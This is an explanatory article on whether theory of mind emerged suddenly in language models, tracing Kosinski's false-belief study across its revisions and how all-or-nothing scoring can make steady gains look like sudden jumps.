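# Did theory of mind emerge suddenly in language models? The false-belief results and the emergent-abilities debate

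## What is a false-belief task, and what does it mean for an ability to emerge?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have long tested for it with the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the reader knows to be false, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Researchers first used the task with children and have since adapted it for infants, adults, apes and, in recent years, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

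In February 2023 the task became the centre of a dispute about how language models acquire abilities. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that models published before 2022 solved virtually no false-belief tasks, while later versions of OpenAI's GPT models solved many. The change looked sudden, but whether it was depends on how one scores the test, and whether the ability "emerged" depends on which of the word's several meanings one uses.

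### The stories and their controls

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known early version of the false-belief task in 1983. In the story, a boy called Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he does not know about the move. In the original sample, none of the three-year-olds pointed to it, but 57% of children between four and six did, as did 86% of those between six and nine, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026). Tasks in which someone moves an object without a character's knowledge are called unexpected-transfer tasks.

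An unexpected-contents task uses a misleading container. In an example from *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), a bag labeled "chocolate" holds popcorn. A character who has read the label but not looked inside will believe the bag holds chocolate, so "chocolate" is the correct answer to a question about her belief, while "popcorn" is the correct answer to a question about what is in the bag.

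Both formats use a false belief because, when a character's belief is true, a respondent can predict what she will do by reporting the facts, without considering her point of view. When her belief is false, reporting the facts gives the wrong prediction. But a false belief allows another shortcut. A respondent who always names the object's original place will get every unexpected-transfer story right, and so will one who has learned from many such stories that the character is always mistaken.

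The remedy is a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character sees the change or otherwise knows the facts. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses such pairs. In one, Sean puts his book in a box. In the false-belief version, he leaves the room and Anna then moves the book to a basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves. The two passages share nearly all their words, but the right answer is the box in the first and the basket in the second. A respondent who always says "box" scores 100% on the false-belief stories, 0% on the controls and 50% overall, the same as guessing. For this reason, Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a judgement about theory of mind should rest on both scores together.

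Trott and colleagues wrote 16 versions of each of 12 stories, for a total of 192 passages. They varied what Sean sees, which location the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last. They also mentioned each location twice, so that always picking the most recent one gives no advantage. The final sentence contains either an explicit cue, which mentions Sean's belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the..."), or an implicit cue, which mentions only his action ("Sean goes to get the book from the..."). Several 2026 studies reuse these passages, which makes their results easier to compare. The 613 people kept in the analysis answered correctly 82.7% of the time, so models should not be judged against a perfect score.

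A good score shows that a model's answers match people's. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the stronger claim that the model reaches those answers by the same kind of computation as people do. Researchers use "has theory of mind" for both, which causes part of the disagreement over language models.

### How to test a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A researcher can therefore test a model on Sean's story in two ways.

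The obvious way to give a language model a false-belief task is to let it write the answer. The researcher supplies the passage with a question or an unfinished sentence, reads the word the model produces, and marks it right or wrong. This is close to what human participants do, but it doesn't show how much more probable that word was than the alternatives. Sometimes the word is neither of the two locations in the story.

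The alternative is to generate no text at all and to look up the probabilities that the model gives to the two candidate words, here "box" and "basket". Researchers usually combine them into a log-odds measure, the logarithm of their ratio. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, define it as

log-odds = log₂ [ p(start location) / p(end location) ]

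where the start location is the object's original place and the end location is its final one. A positive value means that the model favours the start, which is correct in a false-belief story. In a true-belief story the correct value is negative (the team also counts an exact zero as correct there). Some studies use a different base for the logarithm, which changes the units and not the sign. If a location's name takes several tokens, researchers multiply the probabilities of the pieces, or equivalently add their logarithms.

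Suppose that four models, with invented numbers, receive the false-belief version of Sean's story:

| Model | p("box") | p("basket") | Log-odds | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3 | wrong |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1 | wrong |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | +1 | right |
| D | 0.40 | 0.05 | +3 | right |

For model D the ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, which is 2 to the power of 3, so the log-odds are 3. (The rest of the probability goes to other words.) The log-odds rise by the same amount at each step from A to D, but the marks change only once, from "wrong" to "right" between B and C.

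The measure can also show a partial effect of what the character knows. Suppose model D receives the true-belief version and gives "box" 0.40 and "basket" 0.20. Its log-odds are now +1, which is still on the wrong side of zero. But they have fallen from +3, so whether Sean saw the move affected the model's probabilities. Trott and colleagues looked for this shift in text-davinci-002, a later version of OpenAI's large 2020 model GPT-3, and found it. The model's accuracy was 74.5%, which was above chance but below that of their human participants.

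How a model was trained affects what we can infer from its score about where an ability came from. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training is later training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. One form is instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and suitable responses. The text-davinci-002 version of GPT-3 had been trained further to follow instructions, so we cannot tell from its score what text prediction achieves alone.

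A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Researchers can give the same test to a series of checkpoints to follow one model as it learns, much as a developmental psychologist might follow one child instead of comparing children of different ages. Rivière and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers release checkpoints. OpenAI gives outsiders only finished versions of its GPT models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that most providers of closed models do not even disclose a model's size, how much text they trained it on, or whether and how they tuned it to follow instructions.

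### Three claims in one word

In physics and biology, "emergence" has long referred to properties of a whole that its parts lack. Writers on language models also use the word for at least three narrower claims. The first is that a model gained an ability as a by-product of training for something else. The second is that the ability went from absent to present within a small change of scale or training. The third is that observers could not have predicted the ability from what they knew of earlier models.

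Kosinski's title uses "emerged" to mean that the ability arose as a by-product. His March 2023 abstract says it may have "spontaneously emerged as a byproduct" of the models' improving language skills. This is a claim about cause, and it would be just as true if the ability had grown a little with each new model. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, similarly describes abilities that appear unexpectedly and without explicit training, but then ties them to abrupt transitions in complex systems. Writers often shift between meanings in this way. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, collect the rival definitions and find one loose usage, widespread in the media, that covers everything a model picks up implicitly while it learns to predict text.

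Most academic work relies on a different definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They write that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. By size they mainly mean the amount of computation used in training and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They expect performance to stay near random guessing until models reach a threshold size, then rise to well above chance. Their examples include simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation before performance jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters.

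This definition requires an ability to appear sharply and unpredictably, but the ability need not be unintended. Wei and colleagues remark that developers had not explicitly included the tasks in the models' initial training, but they also count as emergent some deliberate training techniques that help only models above a certain size. For one of these, the "scratchpad", researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation. On the addition of eight-digit numbers, it helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more. Another is instruction tuning, which in one set of experiments made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only far larger ones, although another team soon obtained the behaviour in smaller models of a different design.

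An ability can also be unintended but gradual, and false-belief performance may be an example. A base model is trained to predict text and is not separately taught what characters believe, so any accuracy it has on these tasks is a by-product. In their 2026 study, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points on average for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. However, they fitted a straight line, which would smooth over any bend in the trend. The fit was also loose, and the best score came from a model with 13 billion parameters, not the largest one. The results are still enough to show that "unintended" and "sudden" need separate evidence.

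Sharpness and unpredictability are also separate properties, because what one can predict depends on what one measures. Someone who had seen only the marks of models A and B in the table would have expected model C to fail, but might well have guessed its log-odds of +1 after seeing theirs, −3 and −1. Wei and colleagues found something comparable in six of their tasks, where a continuous measure of error improved among small models while accuracy stayed close to chance. They add that this did not let them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply, so a smooth measure does not always make prediction possible.

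Forecasts can also fail because people misinterpret a lack of improvement as models grow. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM, a later model of the same general type, rose above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough without a different design.

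The 2023 GPT result therefore raises separate questions about intention, sharpness and foresight, and the dispute over the apparent jump is mainly about sharpness. One explanation is that the ability itself increased discontinuously, so that later GPT models could do something earlier ones could not. A second is that the ability grew steadily but appeared to jump because there were few models and the scoring was all-or-nothing, with credit for a task only if the model answered every question in it correctly. A third is that the scores did rise quickly, but because OpenAI changed the training between versions in ways that outsiders could not track.

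## What did the 2023 study report, and how did its results change between versions?

Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford's business school, first tested several early GPT models on 20 unexpected-contents stories, a type of false-belief task. The models did poorly, and he put the project on hold. In January 2023 he tried again with OpenAI's latest releases. "Suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right," he recalled that spring (Gilson, 2023, *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*).

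Michal Kosinski posted the preprint on 4 February 2023 and revised it six times before the end of 2024. In those revisions he changed the stories, the scoring and the list of models, and the score of one model, text-davinci-003, fell from 93% to 20%.

### The design of February 2023

For the revision of 10 February 2023, Kosinski used 40 new stories, 20 about unexpected contents and 20 about unexpected transfer. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote them, because the classic stories might have been in the models' training data. In one unexpected-contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The words "popcorn" and "chocolate" appear equally often in the story, so word frequency does not favor either answer.

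After the story came an unfinished sentence, and Kosinski marked the first word that the model added. Each story had three of these prompts. In shortened form, with the right answers in brackets, they were:

| Story | The facts | The belief, named | The belief, not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and the bag | Sam looks inside and sees that it is full of... (popcorn) | Sam believes that it is full of... (chocolate) | Sam is delighted with her find, as she loves eating... (chocolate) |
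| John, whose cat Mark moves from a basket to a box | The cat jumps out of the... (box) | John thinks that the cat is in the... (basket) | John comes home and will look for the cat in the... (basket) |

Kosinski included the last column because a sentence that names a belief may hint that the belief is wrong. He reset the model between prompts so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. He also set the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so it nearly always produced its most probable word.

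Every task also had a mirrored version, in which the bag held chocolate under a "popcorn" label, or the cat ended up in the basket instead of the box. To solve a task, a model had to get all six answers right. Kosinski required this to reduce the role of luck. A model choosing at random between the two words would get all six right about once in 64 attempts.

The mirrored versions can detect a model that simply prefers the word "chocolate", but not one that always answers as if the character is mistaken. True-belief controls would detect the latter, but the scoring did not include them.

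Kosinski ran something close to a control on his two example stories. He gave text-davinci-003 each story one sentence at a time and recorded how the probabilities changed. The probability that Sam "loves eating" chocolate rose to about 80% once the story stated that she could not see into the bag, and fell to about zero after an added passage in which she opened it. He also added a scene to John's story in which Mark moves the cat while John is present, and the probability that John would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10%. So the model's answers depended on what the characters had seen. But he ran this test on only one model and two stories, and the results did not count towards the scores.

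He also tested whether the model could answer correctly from the words alone, without their order. He shuffled the words of each example story 10,000 times and followed each shuffled text with the intact prompts. The model gave all three correct answers for about 3% of the shuffled contents stories and 11% of the shuffled transfer stories, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice between the two words. Word frequencies therefore cannot explain its success on the intact stories. However, shuffling also destroys the sequence of events, so the test could not detect a model that follows a simple rule about that sequence, such as always saying the character will look in the object's first location.

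### The first scores

Kosinski tested eight OpenAI models (GPT-1, GPT-2 and six members of the GPT-3 family) and BLOOM, an open-access model about as large as the largest GPT-3. OpenAI had not published the size of some of its GPT-3 models, so he relied on an outside estimate.

Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks. BLOOM and text-davinci-001, the first version of the largest GPT-3 model, solved about 30%, and text-davinci-002 solved 70%. The newest model, text-davinci-003, which Kosinski also calls GPT-3.5, solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks. That is 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, which appears as 93% in his abstract and 92% in his discussion.

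Kosinski compared these scores with published averages for children. Five-year-olds had averaged 43%, higher than text-davinci-001 and BLOOM. He placed text-davinci-002 at the level of seven-year-olds and text-davinci-003 at the level of nine-year-olds. The comparison is loose. Kosinski pointed out that the models had no drawings or puppets to help them, had to solve several variants of a task, and had to complete open sentences, whereas children often just answer yes or no. Each model's score was also the percentage of tasks on which it got six answers right, and researchers don't usually score children that way.

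The abstract makes the change look more abrupt than the results do. Kosinski wrote there that models published before 2022 "show virtually no ability" to solve the tasks, but text-davinci-001, which he dated to 2020, solved about 30%. BLOOM had the same score and came out in July 2022, six months after text-davinci-002. Someone who read only the abstract would have seen a rise from almost nothing to 70% and then 93%, without the step at 30%.

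Size can't explain the later gains either. Kosinski put all three davinci models at about 175 billion parameters, so as far as outsiders could tell, scores rose from 30% to 93% without a change in size. He wrote that performance grew with the models' "complexity and publication date", but of those two factors, only the date differed among these three. Something else must have changed, and OpenAI's training methods are the obvious candidate.

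### How the results changed

In March 2023 Kosinski added GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, to the study. Later that year, Kosinski added three true-belief controls to every task in *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). In some of these controls the container is transparent, so the character can see what is in it. Each task now had four scenarios, including the false-belief story, plus a mirrored version of each. To solve a task, a model had to answer two prompts correctly for each of these eight scenarios, or 16 in total.

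The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2024. It has the same eight scenarios per task and the same main scores.

| | February 2023 | March 2023 | November 2023 to PNAS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged..." | unchanged | "...Might Have Spontaneously Emerged...", then "Evaluating Large Language Models..." |
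| Models tested | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| True-belief controls per task | none | none | 3, plus mirrored versions |
| Correct answers needed per task | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Models with no or virtually no success | "published before 2022" | "published before 2020" | "older", or "smaller and older" |
| text-davinci-001 | about 30% | about 40% | – |
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | 70% | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 93% (nine-year-olds) | 90% (seven-year-olds) | 20% |
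| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | – | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 | – | 95% | 75% (six-year-olds) |

(A dash means that Kosinski did not test the model or gave no separate score for it in the abstract.)

Between the February and March versions, the child ages matched to the models' scores changed more than the scores themselves. Text-davinci-002 scored 70% in both versions, but its equivalent age fell from seven to six. Text-davinci-003's equivalent age fell from nine to seven, although its score dropped by only about three percentage points. The ages fell mainly because Kosinski replaced the children's averages from a 2012 study with those from a 2001 meta-analysis of 178 studies.

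The new baseline in the March abstract fits the data better because it no longer groups text-davinci-001 with the models that have virtually no ability. It also changes the picture of how the ability arrived, since the scores now rise from roughly zero to 40%, 70%, 90% and 95%, with each step smaller than the one before. Text-davinci-001's own score rose from about 30% to about 40% between versions, a difference of about four tasks out of 40. Even small edits to the prompts could have caused this rise, because one corrected answer can turn a failed task into a solved one.

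*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives Kosinski's results as 10% for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, 35% for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, and 90% for GPT-4. These figures match neither the March abstract nor the November one, so they probably come from the August 2023 revision, the only one in between.

In the February 2024 version, Kosinski cites text-davinci-003's fall from 90% to 20% as an example of how the true-belief controls affected older models. His supplementary figures show that the controls account for only part of the fall. He had also corrected the original stories on reviewers' advice. Without any controls, text-davinci-003 solved 60% of the revised false-belief stories and their mirrored versions. About 30 points of the fall therefore came from the other revisions and 40 from the controls. The 30 points are harder to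 explain, because the revised tasks used two prompts per scenario instead of three, which should have made the false-belief part easier to pass. Perhaps the original wording had made the right answers easier to find.

A loss of 40 points is roughly what one would expect if text-davinci-003 often treated the character as mistaken, regardless of what she had seen. Kosinski, however, warns against reading too much into failures. A model may get the transparent containers wrong because it has not learned what transparency implies, rather than because it cannot track beliefs. He also gives little weight to the psychologist Tomer Ullman's demonstration that text-davinci-003 failed altered versions of two of the stories, since a few chosen failures do not show how often a model fails. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski takes as a sign that its answers are robust.

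The largest rise in scores also fell between different models in each version. In the February version, it was the 40-point rise from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002. In the March version, it was a similar rise from the pre-2020 models to text-davinci-001. In the final version, it was the 55-point rise from text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. Together, the versions therefore do not identify a particular model, or even a particular year, in which theory of mind appeared. A discontinuity is still possible, because on a harder test the largest rise will naturally come at a more capable model.

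Researchers still cite different versions as though they were the same result. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) reports the later finding that GPT-4 performs about as well as six-year-olds. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (June 2026) reports the February 2023 result of 93%, comparable to nine-year-olds. Its table lists GPT-3.5 at the level of nine-year-olds and GPT-4 at that of six- to seven-year-olds, citing Kosinski for both. GPT-4 did better than text-davinci-003 each time Kosinski tested the two together, but a reader of the table would conclude that the newer model was worse.

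### The argument for a by-product

Kosinski softened his wording as the scores fell. He changed "may have" in the title to "might have", and the final title makes no claim about emergence. He also left "spontaneously" out of the PNAS abstract, though he kept it in the abstract of the matching preprint. But in PNAS he still raises the "intriguing possibility" that an ability like theory of mind emerged as an unintended by-product of better language skills.

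His main reason has been the same since the February 2023 preprint. Human writing is full of people who want, believe and misunderstand things, so a model that could keep track of their mental states would be better at predicting text. His example is a sentence in which Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy. To interpret it, a reader has to recognise that Virginie and Floriane may have different thoughts, and that Akasha may not be happy. If theory of mind improves prediction, training a model to predict text could produce it without anyone intending it.

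Kosinski later put this more strongly. In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), he argues that people draw on reasoning, personality and emotion when they produce language, so a language model must represent these processes to predict their next word. This doesn't follow, because a model might predict well enough from cruder patterns in the text, even if representing these processes would help. Kosinski had raised this possibility in 2023. He thought it would be extraordinary if such patterns existed, because people might then be using them to pass false-belief tests too, and psychologists would have to reconsider decades of research.

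Kosinski draws a parallel with humans. People with better language skills tend to do better on tests of theory of mind, those with minimal exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, and the brain regions involved in the two overlap. He also notes that models trained to process images learned to count, and models trained to predict words picked up some arithmetic and translation. According to Kosinski, their creators neither engineered nor anticipated these skills. The examples make it plausible that theory of mind could arise as an unplanned result of training, but they are not evidence that it did.

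Kosinski argued by elimination that theory of mind had probably emerged on its own, not just that it could have. He saw no indication that anyone had deliberately built it into the models, and no research showing that scientists knew how to do so. This is the weakest part of his case, because OpenAI does not disclose enough about its training for outsiders to know what the company aimed for.

In their PNAS letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same scores. They think the "sudden jump in performance" makes it likely that developers trained or engineered the newer models to solve such tasks. They have no direct evidence either, but they propose a test. A model explicitly trained on false-belief stories should still infer a false belief when the container is transparent. Kosinski's controls already included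 transparent containers, and text-davinci-003 had failed on some of them. But a model that had absorbed many false-belief stories from ordinary text might make the same mistake, so the test would not show whether developers had deliberately trained it on these tasks.

In the 2024 text, Kosinski writes that some exposure to similar tasks is "inevitable and central to our argument". He expects theory of mind to emerge, without anyone aiming for it, in models that learn from language full of mental states and characters with false beliefs. He compares this to children, who seem to develop the ability through stories and through contact with people who think differently from them.

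He also found that the models' scores on the contents and transfer tasks correlated at 0.98, and suggested that both tasks drew on a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the 11 models range from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and differ so much in general skill that many pairs of language tests would probably rank them in nearly the same order.

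In the 2024 text, Kosinski came to describe his results as a "gradual improvement in performance" across the models rather than a jump, which his argument does not require. He takes the gradual improvement as a sign that the models' success on false-belief tasks is connected with their command of language.

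## Can all-or-nothing scoring produce the jump?

Kosinski gave a model no credit for a story unless it answered every question about it correctly. This rule can make steady progress look abrupt. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on single questions can double its score on sets of six, because every extra question is another chance to fail. How much the rule affected the GPT models' results depends on how their mistakes were spread across the stories, which the published scores do not show.

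### How a smooth rise becomes a steep one

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many emergent abilities are products of the metric, the rule a researcher uses to turn a model's outputs into a score. They use "emergent" in Wei and colleagues' sense, for abilities that appear sharply and unpredictably as models grow.

They start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Within a family of models, the average loss tends to fall smoothly as the models get larger. For a model with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write

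loss = (N / c)^α

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so that the loss shrinks as N grows. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability of getting one token right:

p = exp(−loss)

This probability rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a task requires n correct tokens, as a long addition does, and that the researcher gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model's mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of getting credit is

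p × p × ... × p = p^n

The same formula applies to questions about a story. The table shows its predictions for Kosinski's original six-question rule and his later sixteen-question rule.

| Single questions answered correctly | Tasks passed, 6 questions | Tasks passed, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 26% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 19% |
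| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column rises by ten points per row. With six questions, the score gains 74 of its 100 points in the last two rows. With sixteen, it gains 81 in the last row alone.

A metric can also create a jump on a single question, as it did for the invented models A to D. Kosinski's scoring combined both effects, since he recorded little more than each model's most probable word and then required six of those words to be right.

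Schaeffer and colleagues add two contributing causes. With too few test items, a low score is hard to tell from zero, and with too few large models, researchers see little of the curve where it rises.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four sizes of GPT-3 then available through OpenAI's service (350 million to 175 billion parameters). The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the researchers gave credit only for completely correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. When they re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer), performance improved steadily with size instead.

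They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models beat chance under the strict rule. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n predicts, although they acknowledge that a model's mistakes are not independent. Four sizes are too few to establish the shape of a curve. But both metrics were applied to the same outputs, so only the scoring can explain the difference in results.

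Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, to study models they could not query. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an "emergence score", which is high when the total rise in performance is large compared with the typical step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities labeled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact string match (which requires the whole answer to be correct).

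The 92% figure doesn't account for how often researchers use those two metrics, and a popular metric will tend to show more cases of emergence simply because it is used more. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple-choice grading, and the emergence disappeared when they re-scored those tasks with the Brier score. For a two-option question, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

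"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some apparent jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives a total of about a million. With so many combinations, a few will probably look abrupt by chance.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt gains. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They also trained networks to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of sets in which every character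 was classified correctly rose sharply.

The experiments show that a metric can create a jump and did so in some published cases, but not that it always does. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### When errors add up along a chain

A Korean benchmark shows how the effect might arise in multi-step tasks. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) uses a program to generate questions about Korean dates and ages. In one, a speaker says on Foundation Day in 1993 that his birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model has to give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It must know when the holiday falls, count back two days, count forward three and convert the result to the lunar calendar. Date questions take five steps, and questions about a person's zodiac sign take up to seven.

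Son and colleagues tested 20 models on 50 questions of each kind. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that point. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 45%. This looks like emergence in the usual sense. Because their program writes a step-by-step solution to each question, the researchers also had GPT-4o compare every wrong answer with that solution and identify the step where the answer went wrong.

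Son and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the results of the weaker models, leaving out the top five, and used it to predict the results of the stronger ones. The prediction worked at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. The last step of a zodiac question is a simple division, which seems unlikely to require a powerful model, so they suggest that errors had accumulated along the chain. A model that gets each of seven steps right 60% of the time would get all seven right on about 3% of the questions, and one at 90% would do so on 48%.

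The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If errors accumulate at every step, the linear trend should start to break down before the last step. Son and colleagues expect that breaking the problems into smaller steps would reveal linear trends throughout, but they did not test this.

In the Korean tasks, a wrong date at the second step makes every later step wrong. Kosinski reset the model between prompts, so an error on one could not carry over to the next. His errors would still not be independent if a model that got one question about a story wrong were also more likely to get the others wrong.

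### Six questions about each story

The February 2023 scores for text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 were about 30%, 70% and 92.5%. If all questions were equally hard and the answers were independent, each model's accuracy on single questions would be the sixth root of its score, or about 82%, 94% and 99%. The rise between the first two models would then be 12 points instead of 40. On this reading, most of the apparent jump comes from the scoring, but the improvement is still substantial, because the share of wrong answers falls from 18% to 6% and then to a little over 1%.

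But the six questions were not independent tests, because they all concerned the same short story or its mirrored version. A model that follows the events but always names the object's real location gets the factual question right in both versions and all four belief questions wrong, so it scores two out of six and fails the task. If a model makes this mistake on some stories and answers every question correctly on the others, its pass rate depends on how many stories trigger the mistake, not on six independent chances of error.

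In the extreme case, a model gets either all six questions about a story right or all six wrong. Its pass rate then equals its accuracy on single questions, so the all-or-nothing rule adds no distortion. If accuracy rose from 30% to 70%, the pass rate would too.

One can calculate the accuracy on single questions for different patterns of failure. A solved task has six right answers, and a failed one has between zero and five.

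| Assumption about failed tasks | text-davinci-001 (30% passed) | text-davinci-002 (70%) | text-davinci-003 (92.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer in each | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Independent errors, equal difficulty | 82% | 94% | 99% |
| Only the two factual answers right | 53% | 80% | 95% |
| All six answers wrong | 30% | 70% | 92.5% |

All four rows fit the published scores exactly. Accuracy on single questions rises by about 10 points from the first model to the last in the top row, and it rises by more than 60 in the bottom row. The third row applies if the models' only mistake was to report the facts when asked about a belief. In that case, the first step is 27 points instead of 40, so the scoring exaggerates a rise that was already large.

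Kosinski's test with shuffled words suggests that a model's answers to prompts about the same story can be correlated. With the words of the popcorn story in random order, text-davinci-003 answered "popcorn" to all three prompts 48% of the time. With the cat story, it answered "basket" to all three 67% of the time. Choosing between two words at random would produce each pattern only 12.5% of the time. Repeating one word always fails, because the factual question and the belief questions have different answers. But these were scrambled versions of two stories, so the results don't show how often the model repeated one word on intact stories.

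The weaker models score higher when each answer is counted separately. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) reports the percentage of correct answers on its own false-belief stories, with 120 variants of each type. The small GPT-3 model text-curie-001 got 65% right and BLOOM got 55%. Under Kosinski's six-question rule, text-curie-001 had solved almost no tasks and BLOOM about 30%. The stories differ, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but they show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still pass very few tasks.

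That doesn't mean text-curie-001 had a partial theory of mind that Kosinski's rule concealed, because a model that guesses between two answers gets about half of them right. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* attributes the weaker models' results to chance or simple response habits. A low score on single questions needs to be interpreted as carefully as a zero under the strict rule.

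Kosinski posted all the models' responses from February 2023 online, so a researcher could count the correct answers to see which row of the table is closest to the truth. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reuses his 40 stories, but with two multiple-choice questions each and new answers from the models, so it cannot show how the original answers were distributed.

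Even a full count of the posted responses would not show how close the other word came to being chosen, because they record only the word each model chose. Kosinski published word probabilities only for his example stories. For GPT-4, he estimated them by having the model complete the same prompt 1,000 times at a higher temperature. One would need probabilities for all the stories and all the models to tell whether they changed smoothly across the models.

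### From six questions to sixteen

Kosinski's later test, which has sixteen questions per task, provides another check on the independence assumption. The sixth root of text-davinci-003's February score implies that it answered 98.7% of single questions correctly. At that rate, it should have passed about 81% of the longer tasks, but it passed 20%. The number of questions therefore cannot explain the whole drop, and the new true-belief controls may explain the rest.

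On the revised stories without controls, where each task had four questions, text-davinci-003 had already fallen to 60%. The fourth root of 60% is 88%, and a model that answers 88% of individual questions correctly would pass about 13% of tasks with sixteen questions. This is within the 95% confidence interval that Kosinski reports for the actual score, 11% to 29%. So the 40-point fall after he added the controls may have come from asking four times as many questions, even if the controls were no harder than the rest.

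But if the answers were strongly correlated, the extra questions would have made little difference, and most of the fall would come from mistakes on the controls. Random slips on sixteen questions would mean that text-davinci-003 was unreliable, while consistent failure on the controls would mean that it had been passing the original stories without taking account of what the character knew. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing its accuracy on the belief questions in the controls and in the false-belief stories.

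The sixteen-question rule also magnifies differences between models. Text-davinci-002 passed 5% of the tasks, text-davinci-003 passed 20% and GPT-4 passed 75%. If errors are independent, these rates correspond to about 83%, 90% and 98% accuracy on single questions, so the 55-point gap between the last two models shrinks to 8 points. GPT-4 also passed 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Single-question accuracies of 99.3% and 96.9% would produce that difference.

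The longer test is also more sensitive to how a researcher grades unclear answers. Most of the models' responses began with one of the expected words, and a program graded them. Kosinski checked the others by hand and marked nearly all of them wrong, though he notes that some were not clearly wrong. For example, a model might say that a detective believes a container is full of "valuable evidence" instead of "bullets" or "pills". If this happened at random to one answer in a hundred, about 15% of otherwise correct tasks would fail.

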